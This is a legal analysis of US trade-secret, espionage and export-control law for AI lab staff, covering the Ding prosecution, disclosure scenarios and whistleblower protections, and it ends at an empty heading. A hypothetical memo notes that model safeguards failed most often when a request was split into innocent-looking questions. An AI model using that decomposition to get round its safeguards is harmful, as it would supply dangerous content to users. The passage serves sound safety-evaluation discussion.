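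Ding argued that the espionage statute could not apply to him because China had not sponsored the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. The statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to a foreign government can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. But Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help China rather than himself. Chhabria had earlier said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

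At trial, Ding's lawyers said that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that the files did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. One lawyer told the jury that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

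On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors then pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from the cloud to his own laptop, but Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

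Ding could have been guilty of economic espionage without ever speaking to a Chinese official, if he had copied the files knowing that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates what the statute requires when it attributes the acquittal to a failure to prove that Ding was working for China.

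The theft counts were easily upheld. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June Chhabria had written that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. The one-day difference in the prison sentence may matter to a noncitizen, because immigration law generally treats a theft conviction with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which usually leads to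 deportation.

Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### What prosecutors have to prove

A trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information. The definition is wider than the EAR's definition of technology, and can include a sales forecast or a release date. The information must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The indictment therefore has several paragraphs on Google's guards, badges, access limits, training and confidentiality agreements.

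The main differences between the charges are these:

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Unlicensed export under ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret | An item, including technology, that needs a license |
| Act | Taking, copying, sending or knowingly receiving it without authorization | The same | Sending it abroad, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person |
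| Recipient | Anyone, or no one yet | Anyone, or no one yet | Someone the license requirement covers |
| State of mind | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will be harmed | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, will benefit | Willfulness |
| Maximum per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million | 20 years and $1 million |

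For commercial AI know-how, theft of trade secrets is usually the easiest of the three to prove. Prosecutors don't have to match each document to an entry on the Commerce Control List, rule out license exceptions or establish the recipient's citizenship. They must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone else, but not that he knew his conduct was illegal. The crime can also be complete before anyone else sees the files. Chhabria considered Ding's thefts complete by April 2023, so those counts didn't depend on whether anyone in China ever read what he had copied.

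The defense's complaint about employee rules has some merit, because a company's decisions about what to keep secret help determine which of its documents the criminal law protects. But breaking a confidentiality agreement is not enough for a conviction, which requires intent to benefit someone economically. An engineer who keeps old design documents out of vanity, with no plan to use them or pass them on, has broken her agreement but lacks that intent.

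The same requirement makes trade-secret law harder to apply to press leaks. Suppose an engineer gives a reporter her company's unpublished training method, without being paid, to show the public that managers ignored a danger in it. Prosecutors could argue that she meant to enrich the newspaper, or a rival that would read the article, but that is a strained account of her purpose. She would need to argue that this was not her purpose, because the limited immunity that Congress gave whistleblowers in trade-secret cases does not cover giving secrets to a reporter. Export law has no such requirement. If sharing the method with that reporter needed a license, and she knew it was unlawful to share it without one, her good motive would not be a defense. So although trade-secret charges were easier to bring against Ding, export charges could be easier to bring against her if the method is controlled.

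### Why there was no export charge

Neither indictment contains an export count. The first lists only theft of trade secrets and forfeiture, and the second adds only economic espionage. Officials had thought of export law, though. The Commerce Department helped to investigate, and the prosecution team included lawyers from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* quotes the deputy attorney general on people who siphon off technology "for unlawful export".

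Prosecutors rarely explain the charges they leave out, but an export case against Ding would have had several problems.

Some of what Ding took may well have been controlled, since the Commerce Control List covers technology for developing certain high-performance computers and chips. But those entries depend on technical thresholds, and Commerce introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, when Ding had already been copying files for almost five months. To bring export charges, prosecutors would have needed to work out which documents revealed controlled technology, and whether that technology was controlled on the date he exported them.

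Prosecutors would also have needed to prove an export. Copying files from one Google account to another does not by itself send them abroad. Ding traveled to China while the files were in his cloud account, and he uploaded more from there in December 2023. If he opened controlled files in China, or carried them in on a laptop, that could have been enough. His one-way ticket might have supported a charge of attempted export. All of this would have been harder to prove than the uploads, which Google's logs recorded.

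An export case might also have forced Google to defend itself, although it was the victim in the trade-secret case and cooperated with investigators. The arrest announcement called Ding a Chinese national but did not give his immigration status. If he did not have a green card, Google would have made a deemed export by showing him controlled chip designs, and his lawyers would have asked whether the company had a license.

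Last, prosecutors would have had to prove willfulness. The confidentiality agreement and the false badge scans were good evidence that Ding knew he was deceiving his employer, but much weaker evidence that he knew an unlicensed export was illegal.

These problems don't fully explain the choice, because prosecutors have also used trade-secret law where export controls much more clearly applied. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in the Los Angeles area, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The Munitions List almost certainly covers such equipment. Yet Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months, according to the Department of Justice. His sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's and close to the one Roth received for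 export offenses.

Peter Williams, who ran a hacking-tools business owned by the defense contractor L3Harris, sold some of its tools to a Russian broker called Operation Zero. In October 2025, he too pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft. The State Department later sanctioned the broker in its first use of a law against foreigners involved in trade-secret theft (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Trade-secret theft seems to be the convenient charge whenever an insider takes a company's information and the company is willing to help prosecutors.

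### Who has faced export charges

Prosecutors have charged technology insiders under export law, but the prominent recent cases mostly involve hardware. The Next Web cites the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors charged over exports of servers to China. Shipments are easier to prosecute than conversations because they have customs forms, a destination and part numbers.

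The case against Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, is closer to one about sharing information. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying design tools and related technology to a Chinese military university. An employee who defied her employer would be in a very different position, because here the defendant was the company and the transfers were part of its business.

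Prosecutors did win export convictions against individuals for sharing information in the same period, but the defendants were in the armed forces. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, had pleaded guilty to selling military documents to a contact who he believed lived in Hong Kong, and was sentenced to seven years in April 2025. That August, a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor, of espionage and of exporting technical data after he sold ship manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer. Both men were charged with unlicensed exports of technical data and other crimes, and both had taken money. The cases show that prosecutors still use the AECA when someone sends documents abroad, but they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a researcher who explains a commercial model to a colleague.

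In the best-known prosecutions of press sources, the government has relied on the Espionage Act, which covers information about national defense. In 1984, for example, Samuel Loring Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, sent three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. The photographs revealed something about what an American spy satellite could see, so prosecutors might have argued that he had exported technical data. They instead charged him with espionage and theft of government property, and he received two years in prison.

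Prosecutors had little need of export law against Morison because his photographs were stamped secret and belonged to the government. An AI company's files are usually neither classified nor government property, so the Espionage Act would be harder to use against someone who gave them to a foreign reporter. The trade-secret statutes would also be hard to apply if she wasn't seeking money or trying to help a competitor. Prosecutors determined to charge her would then have more reason to consider export law than they had with Morison or Ding, but they would first have to show that what she shared needed a license.

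## Telling a foreign colleague or journalist about a model: disclosures worked through

Sharing most facts about a commercial model doesn't require an export license, but sharing a few kinds of file does, and the requirement can depend on the recipient's nationality.

In this example, an American engineer works at a US lab that makes a general-purpose commercial model. She might disclose any of five things the lab has not published: the model's weights; its architecture and training method; the results of tests for dangerous abilities, some of which include biological or hacking details; technology for advanced AI chips; or a memo showing that managers ignored a safety finding.

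She has two Chinese colleagues, one on a work visa and one with a green card. She also knows three reporters: an Indian citizen who works in New York for a Delhi newspaper, a British citizen who works in London for a newspaper there, and an American who works for that London newspaper in New York. She could also post the material on a public website.

The table shows whether she would need a license from Commerce in December 2026. Answers with an asterisk are inferences, because neither Commerce nor a court has settled the point. The others follow fairly directly from the regulations. All the answers assume that no recipient works for a weapons program or a foreign intelligence service, that Commerce has not sent the lab an is-informed letter, and that she gives reporters the material as background, not for publication.

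| Disclosure | Chinese colleague on a visa | Chinese colleague with a green card | Indian reporter in New York | British reporter in London | American in New York, London newspaper | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No* | No | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Architecture and training method | No | No | No | No | No | No* |
| Test scores and summaries | No | No | No | No | No | No |
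| Test results with steps for producing a listed virus | Yes | No | No | No | No | No* |
| Test results with steps for producing ricin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if bound for London* | No* |
| Test results with a method for building hacking tools | Probably not* | No | Probably not* | Probably not* | Probably not* | No* |
| Chip technology that only the newer AI-chip rules cover | No* | No | No* | No | No | No* |
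| Design of fast processor cores | Yes | No | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only if bound for London* | No* |
| Technology for the newest transistors | Yes | No | Only if bound for Delhi* | Probably not* | Probably not* | No* |
| Memo on the ignored finding, without technical detail | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The green-card column is the simplest because the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms. In the United States, she can show this colleague everything in the table, including the steps for producing ricin, but he would need a license to take those steps to Beijing.

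### Weights and training methods

Since the repeal of 4E091, no entry on the Commerce Control List covers the weights of a general-purpose model or the methods a lab used to train it. Both are EAR99, so a researcher can usually share them without a license. She would need to check separately whether she needs one to share them with a citizen of an embargoed country such as Iran.

The weights have an asterisk because a model may be able to write out listed information. Suppose the lab's tests show that its model gives accurate, unpublished steps for producing a listed virus. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who hands over the weights also hands over the steps. The same argument applies to weights that can reproduce military drawings, and the sensible test is again whether the recipient could extract the information with reasonable effort. Commerce has not adopted this reading. If it did,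 exporting many frontier models to China would probably require a license, which is hard to reconcile with Commerce's decision to repeal 4E091 without replacing it.

A specialized biology model is a clearer risk. According to BIS's *Part 742*, Commerce controls software designed for certain DNA synthesizers if the software can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. Commerce also controls technology for developing that software. A model that a lab built to run such a machine could fall under these controls, and so could an explanation of how the lab trained it.

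Posting either the weights or the training method is probably legal under export law, because published technology is outside the EAR. But it is unsettled whether a leak counts as publication. If a court decided it did not, posting would be riskier than telling any one person in the table, since a public website also has readers in Iran and Cuba, where even EAR99 items generally need a license.

### Biological test results

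An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities is much more likely to handle listed technology than one who trains them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how labs check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask the model short factual questions and hold long conversations with it about designing a weapon. They give it multistep tasks, such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafting the matching lab protocol, and sometimes have it engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in. They also record how easily they got past its safeguards.

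This work produces prompts, answers, scores and reports, which have to be considered separately. A score is not technology, because knowing that a model got 80 percent of the virology questions right does not help anyone grow a virus. A wrong answer doesn't help either, though the lab may not know it is wrong until someone tries it. The license requirement covers technology for producing or disposing of a listed organism or toxin. As with most technology entries, it probably doesn't cover general know-how that is not peculiar to the listed item, such as how to keep samples cold.

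If an answer contains unpublished production steps, the recipient's nationality matters. For most listed pathogens, including Nipah virus and the 1918 influenza strain, Commerce requires no license to share such steps with nationals of Australia Group members. The group is a 43-member body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. Britain, Canada and India belong to it, but China, Israel and Russia do not, so the engineer can show the steps without a license to the Indian reporter but not to her Chinese colleague on a visa. Commerce's policy is to refuse licenses for showing them to a Russian expert.

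The exceptions are ricin and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Part 742 requires a license to share technology for producing these two toxins with any country, specifically including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the Australia Group exemption may be enough for labs whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. It is not enough if those staff will read good answers about ricin, an obvious topic for an evaluator to ask about. Without a license, a British scientist in San Francisco can read a model's instructions for producing Nipah virus but not ricin, although ricin can't spread from person to person. This is probably because both toxins are also on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

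The direction of the disclosure also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues say it may be an export when a Canadian researcher designs prompts to get ricin protocols out of a model. That seems right for the answers he gets back, but not for prompts he wrote from his own knowledge. A lab could have him write the prompts and let only Americans read the answers, but it would then lose his judgment on whether the answers would work, which is a large part of the reason to employ him.

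Labs also use outside testers, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Commerce's older opinions on remote use of software did not cover users who received controlled technology, so they would not help a tester in London who got a usable ricin protocol from the model. A license exception covers technology for official use by a foreign government agency working with the United States or an ally on biodefense. The British institute might qualify, but a private consultancy working for a lab would not.

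The State Department's rules are stricter. ITAR covers biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and its exemptions for Australia, Britain and Canada do not extend to these agents. Even an informal conversation with a British colleague about how a model could help turn anthrax into a weapon might therefore need the department's approval.

A first license can take a month or more, but a lab may want to finish its tests in weeks. Both departments can approve repeated disclosures to a named person for several years, so a permanent employee may have to wait only once. The delay is a bigger problem when the lab wants to consult an outside specialist just before a release. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses.

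Bloomfield and colleagues propose a license exception for approved organizations, limited to experts from low-risk countries and subject to screening, record-keeping and audits. They concede that export controls do some good here, because a company that may be liable if its public model gives out controlled information has a reason to check whether it does. Their exception would preserve that incentive because it would cover only the tests, not the finished product. The current rules give a lab reasons to use fewer experts or ask fewer questions, and neither seems likely to make anyone safer.

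### Hacking test results

The Commerce Control List also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a device's defenses to extract data or change how the device runs. A transcript containing the model's instructions for building a new attack may count as technology, but a statement that the model broke into a test network does not.

Commerce does not control such information when someone shares it with the people responsible for fixing a vulnerability so that they can fix it. This protects an engineer who warns a foreign software company about a flaw, but not one who explains the flaw to a reporter. A license exception for cybersecurity items, which is open to most private recipients, probably covers the disclosure to the reporter. But the exception does not apply if the engineer has reason to know that someone will use the information to break into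 systems without permission. She would have trouble relying on it if she gave a working attack to a reporter who had talked about trying it out.

### Advanced AI chips

Commerce's controls on AI chips leave room for some conversations with Chinese engineers in the United States. In June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* required a license to send China the technology for advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, but not for deemed exports of that technology. An engineer could therefore present a design to a Chinese colleague in California without the license needed to email it to Beijing.

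The November 2026 rule changed parts of this section. According to Morrison Foerster, a license is now required for three groups of countries, which include China and Russia, and for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Britain is not among them, so under these rules she could email the technology to the reporter in London without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention the deemed-export exclusion in its summary of the changes, so the exclusion probably still applies.

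The exclusion removes only the license requirements in the newer AI-chip rules. Older entries with different technical thresholds still apply for national security reasons. One of them, 3E002, covers technology for developing or producing fast processor cores, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. An AI chip's cores will often be fast enough to qualify, and the engineer would then need a license to explain the cores' design to her Chinese colleague on a visa.

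A license exception might let her explain the same design to the Indian or British reporter. But she must first get the recipient's written assurance, broadly a promise not to pass the technology on to certain countries, including China. A reporter who hopes to publish the design can hardly make that promise.

A separate control covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers use in their newest processes. The deemed-export exclusion for this technology does not apply to anyone whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China, Russia or certain other countries. The colleague on a visa therefore needs a license, but a colleague who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen does not. For most other technology under the same provision, Commerce exempted people who were already working for affected companies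 on 6 September 2024. It did not exempt Chinese engineers who work on gate-all-around transistors, and refers them to a separate general license.

The Indian reporter can hear about these transistors in New York without a license, but she would need one to email what she heard to her editors in Delhi, because the control on actual exports applies to every country. A license exception for countries with matching controls probably covers Britain.

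### Is evidence of misconduct technology?

The memo can need a license only if it contains technology, which is broadly information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Suppose it makes these points:

- On 3 March the biology team told the head of product that the model gave workable instructions for producing a dangerous virus.
- He answered that the launch date would not move.
- The safeguards had failed in 40 of 200 attempts.
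- They failed most often when the user split the request into several innocent-looking questions.
- The attached transcript shows one of the failures in full.

The first three points are evidence of misconduct and don't count as technology. They cover who knew about the danger, what he decided and how often the safeguards failed. A foreign government that read them would be no closer to building the model or growing the virus. Commerce does not seem to have ruled on a memo like this one, but the definition of technology is clear enough to nearly settle the question.

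The fourth point is more debatable, because a way around the safeguards is arguably information about how to operate the model and so could count as technology. But neither the model nor information about operating it is on the control list, so she would still usually not need a license.

The transcript could change the answer. If it contains production steps for a listed virus, the engineer needs a license to show it to her Chinese colleague on a visa, even though it is attached to evidence of wrongdoing. If the steps are for ricin, she needs one for the British reporter too. She can avoid the problem by removing the steps and keeping the date, the test's reference number and the biologists' opinion that the instructions would work. The reporter would lose very little, since the story is about the managers' decision and no responsible newspaper would print the steps anyway.

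Reporting misconduct without revealing controlled information is sometimes harder. If managers had hidden a defect in a chip, the engineer might be unable to explain it without revealing part of a controlled design. She could still say that the defect existed, how serious it was and who had covered it up, but an outside expert might not believe her without the details.

If a company stamped the whole memo "export controlled", a launch decision in it still would not count as "technology", because the regulations define that term. But she should take the stamp seriously, since a colleague may have noticed something controlled on a page she skimmed. If she shared the memo unedited and it did contain controlled steps, prosecutors would use the stamp as evidence that she knew she needed a license.

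### Giving material to a newspaper to print

The answers for reporters can change if she wants the newspaper to publish the material itself, because eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* also exempts material sent to editors for publication.

Read literally, this rule has a perverse result for the ricin steps. The engineer needs a license to send them to London so that the reporter can check her story, because she does not intend anyone to publish them, but she may not need one if she sends them hoping the newspaper will print them. A jury would probably doubt that she expected a newspaper to print instructions for making a poison. The exclusion is more useful for something a newspaper might plausibly publish, such as a diagram of a chip.

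She also can't be sure that the rule applies to reporters. It mentions co-authors, editors and reviewers, so she would be safer sending the material to an editor.

A bigger problem is that her employer has not agreed to publication. In its old questions and answers, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), Commerce told scientists that they could publish without a license, but that the result would "of course" be different if an employer had restricted publication. That comment was about the rule on fundamental research. The current rule on submissions to newspapers does not mention employers, and no court appears to have decided whether an employer's objection matters.

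The nationality of a reporter in London can matter too. BIS treats a release outside the United States to a citizen of a third country as a "deemed reexport" to that country, with some exceptions. Suppose the engineer sends steps for producing a listed virus to the London newspaper, and an Israeli on its staff reads them. The engineer needed no license to send them to Britain, but Israel is outside the Australia Group, so the newspaper may have needed one to show them to him.

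The American reporter in New York is not a foreign person, even though her newspaper is. Talking to her is probably not an export, because the EAR assign a release to the recipient's country of citizenship or permanent residency, which fits a human being much better than a company. Prosecutors might still argue that telling an employee is the same as telling her employer. If she worked in London, emailing her technology from the United States would be an export regardless of her citizenship.

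### Weapons and military uses

A recipient's plans can turn a "No" in the table into a "Yes". Commerce's catch-all rules cover exports that are not on its list but are meant for certain uses, including nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for naval ships. The engineer does not need a license to explain a training method to her colleague on a visa if he is going to stay in California and improve a chatbot. She will probably need one if he has told her that he is leaving to design missile warheads in China and wants the method for that work.

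The rules on military recipients are less consistent. For China, the rule on ordinary military users has traditionally covered only specified items from the control list, which do not include EAR99 weights. The rule on military intelligence covers every item subject to the EAR. On that reading, the engineer would need a license to send the weights to a Chinese army intelligence unit but not to an army logistics office. Few companies would rely on that distinction, and Commerce could require a license for the logistics office too by issuing an is-informed letter.

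The November rule restricts both advanced chips and the technology associated with them when they go to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of Commerce's measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An engineer who sends controlled server designs to a data center in Portugal might need a license if she knows that a Chinese company will rent most of it.

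BIS also regulates the activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, whether or not they send anything, if those activities relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military-intelligence work. For this purpose, the term also includes anyone physically in the United States, so it covers the colleague on a visa. An engineer who uses only published papers to help a foreign missile program can still break this rule.

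It also worries people who test models for dangerous biological abilities, because the rule forbids any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons. An evaluator who gets a model to describe such a weapon has literally helped to produce a design. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count, but want Commerce to say so explicitly. They are surely right about the law, since the test does not help anyone trying to build a weapon. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that a researcher who followed her lab's safety procedures knew she was acting unlawfully.

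The catch-all rules should rarely matter for journalists, because newspapers do not build weapons. They could matter if a "reporter" turned out to be an intelligence officer. An engineer who was fooled would lack the knowledge the rules require, but one who noticed that the reporter asked only about missile guidance and had never published an article might have it.

### Causing or helping someone else's export

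An engineer can be liable without talking to a foreigner. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, any act that causes a release to "yourself or another person" needs the same authorization as an export. If she gives an American's password to her Chinese colleague, who is on a visa, knowing that he will use it to open the ricin transcripts, she needs a license, just as she would to read them to him. If he borrows the password without her knowledge, he has caused a release to himself.

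This matters most for the American reporter in New York. The engineer can legally show her the ricin steps, because no foreign person has received them. But if the reporter says she will email the file to her editors in London that evening, and the engineer then gives her a copy, the engineer may be liable. Sending the steps to London requires a license, and ECRA punishes people who cause or aid a violation. The general federal law on causing crimes goes further. It makes a person guilty if they willfully cause an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, even if whoever carries it out is innocent. The reporter's ignorance of export controls would therefore not protect an engineer who knew about them.

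Her position would be better if she had only let the reporter read the file in her apartment, or had asked the reporter to keep it in the United States. Prosecutors can't infer that she willfully caused an export just because the reporter works for a foreign newspaper. They would look for evidence that she expected the file to go abroad and knew that sending it without a license was illegal. Commerce could bring a civil case on weaker evidence.

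The same issue arises with the colleague who has a green card. He is allowed to read the steps in California. If he later takes them to Beijing, he is the one exporting them, and the engineer is liable only if she knew about the trip and helped him prepare for it.

The American reporter can forward the memo to London, or to anyone else, once the engineer has removed the technical detail. Commerce's rules do not require a license to send it anywhere, so neither woman violates them by helping to send it.

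## Whether whistleblower law answers an export charge

Whistleblower laws mostly restrain employers. They can stop a company from firing or suing someone who reports wrongdoing to the right people, but they do not stop a prosecutor from bringing an export charge. A worker who reports to an American official has usually exported nothing, so she seldom needs a defense to such a charge, though she may well need one if she goes to a foreign newspaper.

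Suppose an engineer in California tests a frontier model and finds that it gives usable, unpublished steps for producing ricin. Her managers hide the result and tell the public that the safeguards work. She writes a memo about this and attaches the transcript, which would need an export license for any country. She sends both to a federal agency, then to Congress, then to a newspaper in London.

Three measures bear on her case. The first is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley. The second is SB 53, California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The third is an immunity from trade-secret claims in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

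| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill, not law | In force since January 2026 | In force since May 2016 |
| Who can use it | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Any individual |
| What they can report | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger"; security lapses that could let someone take advanced AI | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | A suspected violation of law |
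| Permitted recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | Federal, state and local officials and attorneys, in confidence; courts, under seal |
| Defense to an export charge | No | No | No |

### Reporting to a federal agency

If the official who reads the engineer's transcript is a US citizen or green-card holder working in the United States, the engineer has not exported anything, even if her employer objects. The EAR and ITAR regulate sending information abroad and releasing it to foreign persons, and she has done neither.

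She does need to think about who will open the file. An agency may use contractors who are foreign nationals, and California's attorney general may have noncitizens on staff. Export law has no general exception for lawyers either, so a British associate at her law firm counts as a foreign person. She could send the memo first and ask who will handle the transcript. If a foreign contractor opened it without her knowledge, prosecutors would struggle to prove that she acted willfully.

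SB 53 probably protects the engineer's job, because testing for dangerous abilities is work the law covers. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A chip designer at the same lab who saw the same memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

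The company could still dispute that the danger was "catastrophic". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so managers might argue that an attack would fall short of that threshold. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that an attack could meet it. She could also rely on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

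A civil suit should fail too. SB 53 forbids the company to enforce a contract that prevents her from making a protected report. The trade-secret immunity blocks lawsuits and prosecutions under trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 helps her qualify for that immunity because it makes some safety failures illegal that otherwise might not be.

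The immunity does not limit liability for acts that other laws prohibit, so it does not protect her from export charges. The statute's example of such an act is gaining access to material by unauthorized means, so she could also face charges if she broke into a colleague's account to get the transcript.

If her lab has federal contracts, older laws for contractors' employees may also protect her. Those laws cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only reports made to certain recipients, including inspectors general and Congress.

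### What Commerce does with a report

The engineer's memo might also reveal an export violation, for example if the lab had let foreign testers read the ricin steps without a license. If Commerce investigates, section 4820 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires it to withhold the evidence from the public, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The same rule covers license applications and requests for classifications. A reporter therefore can't normally obtain the memo through a freedom of information request. This gives the engineer some privacy, but the public may never learn what she reported.

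The provision does not keep the engineer's report from prosecutors. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that a similar clause in an earlier export law barred releasing confidential trade information to the public, but not to other federal agencies. ECRA goes further and requires officials to share information relevant to enforcement with the agencies responsible for it. If the engineer mentions in her report that she once emailed the transcript to a friend in London, she may be confessing to a crime.

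ECRA gives a whistleblower immunity only if Commerce demands her testimony and she specifically claims her privilege against self-incrimination. The government can then compel her to answer, but prosecutors cannot use her answers, or evidence derived from them, against her. She gets no such protection if she volunteers the same facts in a memo, so she should see a lawyer before describing her own conduct.

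The confidentiality provision is aimed at officials. It does not appear to forbid a company's employee from revealing the company's own license application, although her confidentiality agreement might. The application could also contain controlled technology, which she would have to remove before showing the application to a foreigner.

### Going to Congress

Members of Congress are citizens, so giving one of them the transcript in Washington is not an export. Most of their staff aren't foreign persons either, but some offices host visiting fellows from other countries.

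Her protection against dismissal is less certain than at the first step. SB 53 covers reports to "a federal authority" without defining the phrase, and a company could argue that it means only an executive agency. The laws for contractors' employees explicitly cover reports to Congress, but they apply only if her lab has federal contracts.

The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a "Federal, State, or local government official", which probably includes a senator. The whistleblower must report in confidence, so she should give the transcript to a committee privately. If she read the steps aloud at a televised hearing, she would lose the immunity and reveal them to viewers abroad.

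Commerce must also give export files to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member requests them. The committee may not reveal confidential material from those files unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. This restriction covers what the government obtained under the export laws, so it would not stop a committee from releasing a memo that the engineer supplied directly.

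A member of Congress's immunity would not protect the whistleblower. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him and his aides for their legislative acts, but the Court allowed a grand jury to investigate the source of the documents.

### The federal bill

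Grassley's bill would reduce the risk to her job from the first two steps. It names Congress and regulators as recipients and has no 50-victim threshold. An employee who won her case would get her job back with double back pay, and the company could not force her into arbitration. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the bill the strongest of the current proposals because it protects warnings about serious dangers that are not yet illegal.

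However, the bill protects only a "lawful act". Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they had acted in good faith. The bill's text requires a reasonable belief about the wrongdoing they report, but that belief does not make an illegal disclosure legal. If the engineer sent the ricin steps to an unlicensed foreign recipient, her employer could argue that the bill did not protect her job, let alone stop a prosecution.

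In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. If Grassley's bill is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

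Twenty-two groups endorsed the proposal in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But AI legislation in general has moved slowly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

California's whistleblower protections could also disappear. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft would override state AI laws. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a whistleblower's protection under it could depend on whether Congress includes an exception for whistleblower rules.

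### A foreign regulator or safety institute

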